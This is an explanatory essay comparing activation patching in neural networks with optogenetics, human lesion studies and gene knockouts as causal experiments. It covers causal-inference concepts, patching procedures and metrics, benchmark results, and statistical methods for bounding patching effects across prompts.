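# Activation patching compared with optogenetics, brain lesions and gene knockouts as causal experiments

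## What a matched causal experiment is, and the four tools compared

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of an artificial neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a single internal value with the value it took on a different input, and compares the result with the unaltered run. Neuroscientists have asked similar questions about brains for much longer. They suppress chosen cells with light (optogenetics), study people with brain damage, and breed animals that lack a gene. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) class optogenetics and activation patching together as methods for learning how a system physically carries out its processing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two fields face the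 same difficulties in moving from an experimental result to a claim about mechanism.

All these experiments test whether a given part caused a given behaviour. They differ mainly in what the experimenter can compare the altered case with.

### One unit, two outcomes

A causal effect is the difference between two outcomes of the same unit. The unit is the single thing that receives or escapes the intervention: one run of a network on one prompt, one trial with a mouse, one animal, one patient. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the unit receives the intervention and Y(0) for the outcome if that same unit does not. The effect is then

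Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose a patient names 40 out of 60 pictures after a stroke and would have named 55 without it. The effect of the stroke on that patient is −15. No one can measure the 55, because the patient did have the stroke. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Only one of a unit's two outcomes can be observed, so the other has to be estimated from other observations.

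Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. This matters for networks because a researcher can set an internal value to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt, and these interventions can have different effects.

One way around the missing outcome is to argue that some other observation equals it. In Holland's example, anyone who flicks a light switch believes they know what the lamp would have done otherwise, because they saw it a moment earlier. This belief assumes that the lamp's response does not depend on when the test happens (temporal stability) and that the earlier observation did not change the lamp (causal transience). A laboratory scientist can instead prepare two specimens so carefully that one may stand in for the other, an assumption Holland calls unit homogeneity. He regards all three assumptions as strictly untestable, because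 careful work can make them plausible but cannot prove them.

Randomised groups take another route, which gives up on the individual. The target becomes the average effect over a population,

T = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over all units. If a coin toss decides which animals receive the intervention, the untreated animals' average is a fair estimate of what the treated animals would have scored. Without the coin toss an extra term appears. Holland shows that, when the intervention shifts every unit by the same amount T, the observed difference between the treated and the untreated group equals

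T + {E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]}.

The term in braces is the gap that would have existed between the groups anyway. If stroke patients are older than the control volunteers, and age slows naming, the result includes the effect of age. Even when the randomisation is sound, T is an average, and it may not describe any unit well if the effect varies widely from unit to unit.

Interleaved trials combine the two approaches. The experimenter mixes trials with and without the intervention in one session with the same animal, ideally in random order. Differences between animals then don't affect the comparison, and slow changes such as fatigue affect both kinds of trial similarly. The design still depends on causal transience, because an altered trial must not change the trials after it. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes how this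 can fail. An animal that sees the laser light can learn to recognise the altered trials and change its strategy on them, and rewarding it on those trials may encourage it to learn another way of solving the task.

*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) argues that randomisation guarantees a causal conclusion, and that acting directly on the brain does not. If an experimenter plays sounds from random positions and only records from the auditory pathway, the link from sound to neural response is causal. But the link from that response to the animal's choice is still a correlation, because the experimenter randomised neither.

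### Why a network's run can be repeated

A language model is a program that turns text into scores for what should come next. The program splits the text into short pieces called tokens, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The numbers that fix this arithmetic are the weights. Training adjusts them, and in a patching experiment they stay frozen. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole process in three short lines:

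a⁽⁰⁾ = x,
a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L,
y = a⁽ᴸ⁾.

Here x is the input, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the fixed function that layer l applies, and y is the output. The intermediate values a⁽ˡ⁾ are the activations. Nothing in the chain refers to the time of day or to earlier prompts. The same prompt therefore gives the same activations and the same scores on every run, so long as the software carries out the arithmetic identically each time. (If a chat program picks its next word partly at random, it does so after this computation has ended.)

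Holland's conditions for the light switch thus follow from how the network is built. Frozen weights keep its response stable over time, and a patched run leaves no trace in them that could affect a later run. The fundamental problem strictly speaking remains, because there are still two runs, but it is reduced to an assumption that the computer's arithmetic is repeatable. A researcher can check this by running the unaltered prompt twice. A neuroscientist has no equivalent check, because the same trial cannot be repeated exactly.

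Exact repetition leaves some causal questions open. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions by the evidence they need: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing it would have altered the outcome in a particular case. In their example, suppose that replacing an activation makes a model refuse a harmful request it had complied with. The researcher may conclude that the change causes refusal in that run, but needs further evidence to show that it would do so on other prompts or that the altered activation is *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues regard claims about interventions that nobody has carried out as largely unverifiable.

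### The four tools

Activation patching takes its replacement value from a second run on a counterfactual input, which the researcher chooses to differ from the original in a specific respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If inserting a value from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that value carries information about the landmark.

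Optogenetic silencing briefly suppresses neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes how experimenters make a genetically defined group of cells produce light-sensitive channels or pumps. They then shine light on the cells through an implanted fibre or from above. The light may inhibit the target cells directly, or it may excite neighbouring cells that normally inhibit them.

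Lesion studies in people begin with damage that no experimenter chose. After a patient with a speech defect died, the nineteenth-century physician Paul Broca examined his brain and found damage in the left frontal cortex. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* lists Broca's work, along with Carl Wernicke's work on patients who had trouble understanding speech, among the early cases in which the loss of a brain area pointed to its function.

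A knockout is an animal bred or engineered to lack a working copy of a gene. Researchers compare it with animals that have the gene, preferably littermates. The intervention targets a molecule rather than a brain region, and in a standard knockout it is present from conception.

| Tool | Unit | Control | Duration | Reversible? | What else differs between treated and control cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
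| Activation patching | One run on one prompt | The same prompt, run again without the patch | One run | Yes, completely | Only the consequences of the patch, though the inserted value may not fit its new surroundings |
| Optogenetic silencing | Usually one trial | Interleaved trials without silencing, in the same animal | Milliseconds to hours | Mostly; learning and tissue heating can outlast the light | Trial history, alertness, visible light, heat, spread to nearby cells |
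| Lesion in a patient | One patient | Other people, or rarely the same patient's earlier scores | Permanent | No, though behaviour may recover | Age, health, education, exact extent of damage, compensation since the injury |
| Knockout | One animal | Littermates with a working gene | Usually the whole life | No, in the standard form | Development without the gene, effects in other organs, compensation by other genes |

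The tools differ most in the last column. In a patched run, everything computed before the patch matches the control run digit for digit. The inserted value comes from another context, so it can still be a poor match for the values around it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions this limitation alongside the problem of redundant circuits.

Slonina and colleagues describe a trade-off in every method of inactivating brain tissue. Making sure to reach the whole target risks disturbing its neighbours and overstating the target's role, while staying safely inside the target may spare enough of it to support the behaviour, which understates its role. Lesions also damage the blood supply and nerve fibres that only pass through the target.

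### Necessity and sufficiency

Under stated conditions, a part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when that part is removed or disrupted, and sufficient if activating or restoring that part alone produces the behaviour. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* explains that neuroscientists test for necessity by inhibiting a circuit and for sufficiency by activating it. In artificial neural networks, Heimersheim and Nanda test for necessity by copying a value from a failing run into a working one. They test for sufficiency by copying a value from a working run into a failing one and checking whether the behaviour returns.

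A small logic circuit shows why neither property implies the other. Let C be a component that drives the output and depends on components A and B.

If C needs both A and B, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. Restoring only A in a failing run does not fix the run, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, but disrupting A alone has no effect, because B still works. A researcher who only disrupted A and B one at a time in this second circuit would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

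Experiments on brains give similar results. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which inactivating both the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring region, the dorsal zone, impaired the ability to locate sounds as severely as is usually blamed on the loss of the primary cortex. Inactivating only one of the two regions did not produce impairments that large. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook what a region can do. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, was not necessary for retrieving memories, meaning that it was dispensable under the conditions tested. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that anyone who planned experiments from those studies alone might never have discovered that activating the dentate gyrus can be sufficient for retrieval.

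Sufficiency in a patching experiment is also weaker than the word suggests. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's value in a failing run is enough to restore the answer. The attention head was still necessary, because the neuron's value came from an earlier run in which the head had copied "Nobel".

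### Direct and indirect effects

In that example the attention head affects the answer only through the neuron. This is an indirect effect, meaning one that passes through a named intermediate. A direct effect reaches the outcome without passing through that intermediate. *PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates direct and indirect effects.

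To state this exactly, let A be the part under test and B the intermediate. Write Y(a, b) for the outcome when A has value a and B has value b, and write B(a) for the value that B takes of its own accord when A is a. Changing A from 0 to 1 then has

- a total effect of Y(1, B(1)) − Y(0, B(0)),
- a direct effect of Y(1, B(0)) − Y(0, B(0)),
- an indirect effect of Y(0, B(1)) − Y(0, B(0)).

In a system where B = 2A and Y = 3A + 4B, raising A by 1 has a direct effect of 3 on Y and an indirect effect of 8 through B, for a total of 11. The direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total. If B copies A, and Y is 1 only when both are 1, then changing A from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because neither route can change Y while the other stays at its old value. This is equivalent to the circuit that needs both components.

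Measuring the direct effect of A requires giving A its new value while B keeps the value it would have had if A had not been changed. A researcher can do this in a network by recording B's value in the unaltered run and holding B there, but in an animal no one knows what B would have done on that trial. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experimenter who uses light to control the neurons that run from area A to area B. The experiment shows that those neurons influence both area B and the behaviour, but not that area B drives the behaviour, because the same neurons may act by another route.

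We also can't tell what a part does from any of these quantities. Jazayeri and Afraz repeat the old riddle of whether a transistor's function is to reduce noise if removing it from a radio makes the sound noisier. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, and they ask researchers to state in advance which operation a component performs and what else should change or stay the same if that is right.

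### Olah's 2021 note

In a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, described the practical advantages of studying networks rather than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise or fatigue, and the neurons will be unchanged when they return later. They also have all the connections and their strengths, whereas neuroscientists are still working to map the connections alone. They can easily remove a neuron, fix its value, or edit individual weights.

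Olah adds that laboratories can all study the same model. He and his collaborators call one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 a car detector, and anyone with a copy of the network can examine that same neuron, which laboratories studying different animals cannot do. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) makes the related point that language models permit precise and reversible interventions that would be impossible or unethical in people.

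Olah's note is an informal argument that doesn't test its claims. He writes that he doesn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience", and he doesn't measure how much faster understanding of a network advances. Some of the advantages he lists come from the kind of image network he had in mind. He estimates that early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, against about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex, and he attributes the small number to many neurons sharing the same weights across the image. The advantage of a common model also depends on access. Ku and colleagues note that the weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that built them, and an outside laboratory cannot patch a model without its weights.

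## Activation patching: changing one part of a replayed run

A patching experiment needs three runs of the same network: one on each of two prompts, and a patched repeat of one of them.

### The procedure

With the prompt pair that Heimersheim and Nanda use, the steps are these.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect: "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". Ideally both split into the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
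2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the Louvre run, and let the computation continue.
5. Compare the two scores with those from step 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other activation of interest.

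To see what a patch can and can't affect, it helps to know how the layers fit together. Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a running total for each token and add to it in every layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the total for token i after layer l as

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

Here h is the running total, which is a list of numbers. The term a is the contribution of the attention heads, which collect information from this token and earlier ones, and m is the contribution of a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes one token at a time.

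Suppose the researcher overwrites the MLP's contribution in layer 15 at the last token of "Colosseum". The weights and the prompt stay the same as in the unaltered run, as does everything the network computed before the patch, including layers 1 to 14 and the attention heads of layer 15. The activations at the earlier token "The" also match in every layer, because information in these models passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. The patch may change the running total at the patched token from layer 15 on, the higher layers at later tokens, and the final scores, all of which the network recomputes with its usual arithmetic.

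A researcher can patch something as large as the whole running total at one token or as small as a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the large pieces and narrowing down. Some large effects are trivial. The model computes its answer from the running total at the last token after the last layer, so replacing that total gives the other prompt's answer regardless of how the network arrived at that answer.

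Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the same sentence about the Colosseum could give different results depending on the second prompt. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark. If the second prompt is the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates activations that carry the language, and may miss the parts that retrieve the Colosseum's location. Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

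### Measuring the effect

The scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens are called logits. A higher logit means a more probable token, but the numbers have no fixed zero, and adding 1 to all of them changes nothing. Researchers therefore usually compare two of them. For the Colosseum prompt the logit difference is

LD = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris").

It is positive when the model favours Rome. By convention the prompt whose answer the researcher wants to explain is the clean prompt and the other is the corrupted one, even when, like the Louvre prompt, it is a perfectly good sentence. If the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts one clean activation, the normalised effect is

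(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The score is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75, so patching one activation moved the model three quarters of the way from the Paris answer to the Rome answer. The scores of all components need not add up to 1, because a later component that receives the same information could also score 0.75.

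The logit difference has two advantages. It is unaffected by a component that raises the scores of all city names equally. Also, because each layer adds to a running total, contributions to the logits are nearly additive, unlike contributions to the probability. If Rome and Paris were the only possible answers, the three runs in the example would give Rome a probability of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92. Measured by probability, the same patch would score 0.93 instead of 0.75, because the probability was already near its maximum. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

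They also warn that a patch can produce a false positive by damaging the model so that it no longer favors either answer. In the example, this would raise the logit difference from −2.0 to 0 and give a score of 0.33, even though the patch had restored no information about the Colosseum. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether Rome rose or only Paris fell. Counting correct answers is a poor substitute, because many components usually contribute a little each, and the count changes only for one that flips the answer.

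### Restoring a clean value and inserting a corrupted one

The six steps above put a Louvre activation into a Colosseum run, while the worked example did the opposite. In noising, researchers insert a corrupted value into a clean run to test necessity. In denoising, they restore a clean value in a corrupted run to test sufficiency.

Suppose again that a component C depends on A and B. Both A and B equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and we patch only A.

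| How C depends on A and B | C in the clean run | C in the corrupted run | C after restoring A in the corrupted run | C after corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate: C is 1 if both are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (no effect) | 0 (full effect) |
| OR gate: C is 1 if at least one is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (full effect) | 1 (no effect) |
| Sum: C = A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 (half the effect) | 1 (half the effect) |

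Each gate therefore shows up in only one direction, whereas the two directions agree when the contributions simply add.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to tell the gates apart. They search for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a given task, once in each direction. Connections that appear only when they insert corrupted values belong to AND gates, those that appear only when they restore clean values belong to OR gates, and those that appear both ways belong to sums. If one search is more sensitive than the other, the method misclassifies some sums. In the language models they tested, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates joined routes that did different necessary jobs.

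Chen and colleagues point out that most automatic circuit searches only insert corrupted values. Such a search can return a circuit that reproduces the model's answers perfectly but omits one side of every OR gate, because one side is enough to preserve the answer.

The direction of patching also affects how different the prompts should be. Heimersheim and Nanda find that restoring a single value is usually an insensitive test and that corrupting one is often too sensitive. For a first search, they recommend prompts that differ very little, which helps with both problems. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using prompts that differ in everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupting every component outside it, and checking that the behaviour persists.

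### Patching compared with ablation

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Both test whether the model can do without whatever the component contributes, while patching tests whether the model relies on the component for one particular distinction.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Some parts of the model presumably represent that the sentence concerns a political leader, or that the next word should be a country. Ablating those parts could prevent the model from answering "Germany". Patching them between the two prompts has no effect, since they do the same thing in both, so patching finds only the parts that process Merkel and Biden differently.

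Zero is also an arbitrary value. Suppose a neuron's value is 50 on the Merkel prompt and 48 on the Biden prompt, and averages 49 over many sentences. Patching then changes it by 2 and mean ablation by 1, but zero ablation changes it by 50. If zero ablation ruins the answer, the reason may be that later layers normally never receive a value near zero from this neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because values taken from a real run tend to disturb the network less. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patched states often differ from those the network normally enters and can activate pathways that are otherwise hidden.

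### Gender bias and factual recall

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the medical statistics of direct and indirect effects to language models. They compared a neuron to the aspirin a patient takes for a headache caused by a new drug, because part of an effect may pass through either one.

Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt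 and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

The experiment used 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token) and in the first layer.

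The results for attention heads were different. Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as a nurse and a farmer, and intervened on how much attention each head pays to each word. Intervening on ten of the small model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six heads they selected were all in layers 4 and 5. In every comparison, the effects of single heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, so these heads behaved more like the sum in the table than like either gate.

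Meng and colleagues asked where a model stores facts, using a method they called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Finally, they restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.

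Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running total only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. Activations near the end of the network also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output, but no one had reported the site at layer 15. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention contributions separately at the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

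Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLPs were needed for this. They restored a clean running total but froze the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values, so the restored information could reach the answer only by routes that bypass them. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention heads instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. They then edited facts by changing the weights of one of these MLPs, though whether such a map is a good guide to where to edit is a separate question.

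### How much the set-up matters

Meng and colleagues used noise for the corruption and probability for the metric, and for some measurements they restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed these choices one at a time and found that the results depended on all three.

Instead of adding noise, they first changed the prompt to a real alternative, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". On 145 such pairs, the clear peak noise had produced around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared. The peak with noise was two to five times as high on every metric they used. They do not claim the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks on another model, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak.

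Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts more than the fact being tested. They used a task in which the model's relevant parts were already known, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads still attended to the correct name, which was now the other one. When they added noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a name swap but only to 0.49 after noise. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise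 than Meng and colleagues used.

The choice of metric also changed where the effects were concentrated. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall at the last token of the subject's name. When Zhang and Nanda used token replacement, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens of the name if they measured probability, but only 1.22 times if they measured the logit difference. When they used noise and measured the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

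Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In the task with names, the average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to score −0.027 or lower. But the corrupted run gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. A head already known to reduce performance scored −0.022 and was not detected. Zhang and Nanda did detect it when they used the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

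The last choice was how many layers to restore together. In the noise experiment, restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs at once gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as restoring each MLP separately and adding up the effects. The layers may together carry out a computation that none of them can do alone, or restoring them as a group may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the peak reflects the effect of the whole group, and a single layer near the group's centre may have little effect on its own.

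Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens rather than adding noise, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before groups of layers. They tested models with up to 6 billion weights and only restored clean values in corrupted runs.

### Patching methods in 2025 and 2026

The amount of computation patching requires has shaped much of the later work. Every patch requires another run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes in applying the method to models that turn images and written instructions into actions. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each of them on 1,000 prompts takes 1.2 million patched runs. Testing each connection between components would take many more, because there are far more connections than heads.

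Attribution patching approximates activation patching with less computation. It uses one backward pass through the network to calculate how steeply the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying this slope by the size of the intended change predicts the effect of the patch. The prediction is exact if a graph of the output against the activation is a straight line. If the output were instead the square of an activation, and a patch raised that activation from 1 to 3, the output would rise by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching would predict a rise of only 4. A common improvement, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the old value and the new one.

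Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on equal terms. It has four tasks, covering names, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and it fixes the counterfactual input for every prompt. To test a proposed circuit, the benchmark leaves the circuit alone and replaces everything outside it with values from the counterfactual run. The score has the same form as the normalised logit difference:

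faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD empty) / (LD full − LD empty).

Circuits range from the full model, with nothing replaced, to the empty circuit, with everything replaced. Mueller and colleagues compute this score for circuits of many sizes. One measure they report is the average distance from a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. For circuits chosen at random, this distance is about 0.7.

Integrated-gradient attribution did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching of every connection did not always do best, even though it measures what attribution only estimates. On the task with names, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion weights, where one integrated-gradient method did better, scoring 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection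 separately, and replacing many together can have quite a different effect, as with the gates.

Circuits found with counterfactual values also beat those found with averages. For the names task in GPT-2 small, basic attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages (lower is better). But the benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual values, which favours methods that use them in the search.

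A second part of the benchmark tests what an activation represents. In one test the model receives "17 + 25 =", where the units carry a 1 into the tens. The researcher replaces the part of an activation thought to hold this carried digit with its value from "30 + 47 =", where nothing is carried. If that part does hold the digit, the answer should change from 42 to 32. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 65% of tests at its best layer in the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model. A swap is much less likely to produce a specific predicted answer by accident than to lower performance by accident.

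*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections that supported the right answer on some samples and opposed it on others. The entry that discarded these connections equalled or beat the earlier methods on several tasks, but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.45 where the best earlier method had scored 0.09 (lower is better).

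Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the errors in attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction, which takes account of the curve as well as the slope. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang use real patches to correct the estimates. They found that many estimates on a single prompt err in the same direction, so they patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The method also improved estimates on a model with 32 billion weights. A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and learning it from a few prompts reduced the error in average effects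 by 75% to 79% on factual completion. These figures are for components patched one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

Recent studies also tend to interpret patching results carefully. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which patches models as they read computer code, follows Heimersheim and Nanda in treating the results as evidence of causal contribution under a specified set-up. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) checks that its metric tracks the behaviour under study before using that metric to look for a circuit.

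*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that an activation may matter because it collects what earlier components have computed, in which case the patched component's own weights need not contain the ability. The paper therefore intervenes on weights instead of activations to find where the ability originates.

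## What exact replay buys, and when a run cannot be replayed exactly

Exact controls let a researcher reach the same precision with far fewer runs. Let A be a unit's score without the intervention and B its score with it. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance is zero if the scores come from two separate groups, so the variances add. If both scores come from the same unit, subtracting one from the other cancels whatever makes that unit score high or low in both conditions.

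Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 in each condition, and a researcher wants to estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.1. With separate groups of n units, the squared standard error is (4 + 4)/n, which must equal 0.01, so each group needs 800 units. If each unit instead supplies both scores, and the scores correlate at 0.99, their covariance is 0.99 × 2 × 2 = 3.96. The variance of the difference is then 8 − 7.92 = 0.08, and 0.08/0.01 = 8 pairs are enough. That is 16 runs instead of 1,600, although a careful researcher would use more because 8 pairs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

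The number of pairs needed rises quickly as the match gets worse. At a correlation of 0.9 the same precision takes 80 pairs, and at 0.5 it takes 400. Interleaved trials fall somewhere in this range, because two trials share an animal and a day but the brain's activity still varies from one trial to the next.

Exact replay doesn't guarantee a high correlation either. On each prompt, A − B is the patch's effect with its sign reversed, so the variance of the difference is the variance of the effect across prompts. In the example, a correlation of 0.99 means the effects have a standard deviation of only about 0.28. If the patch instead eliminated the behaviour on every prompt, all the patched scores would be 0, so the covariance would be 0 and pairing would not reduce the variance of the difference.

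### Uncertainty about other prompts

Repeating a patched run on the same prompt gives the same number, so it adds no information. A researcher who counted a hundred repeats as a hundred observations would report a standard error far too small. The remaining uncertainty is about how the patch would affect untried prompts.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, builds a statistical method on this point. Researchers first state which prompts and which interventions their claim covers. The quantity they estimate is then

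θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is a prompt drawn at random from the stated collection, I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, Y is the normalised effect described earlier, with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. (This hides any patch that makes matters worse.)

The simplest interval uses a classical inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n scores lies within

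√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of θ. For 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 takes 738 prompts and a margin of 0.01 takes 18,445.

This formula assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. In practice, people look at the results after a few hundred prompts and decide whether to go on, which makes a misleading result more likely. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals (one for each sample size) that all contain θ at once with the stated probability. One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to 1. The resulting intervals are wider. At 2,000 prompts, the margin rises from 0.030 to 0.070.

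A second construction narrows the interval further. It assigns each candidate value m of the average an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new score to try to show that the average is not m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the researcher can discard every m whose gambler reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the gamblers betting against wrong values reach 20 units quickly, and the interval shrinks fast.

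Asiaee tried both constructions on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must supply the correct one of two names. Five circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the clean behaviour on average. After 2,000 samples, the margin was about 0.070 with the first construction and 0.005 with betting. Establishing that the largest circuit recovers at least 0.90 took 1,875 samples with the first construction and 102 with betting.

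The smallest circuit contains only the three heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence, and it still recovered 0.964. Like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, these heads score well because their restored values already contain the results of earlier components. The narrow interval around 0.964 is therefore not evidence that the three heads perform the whole task.

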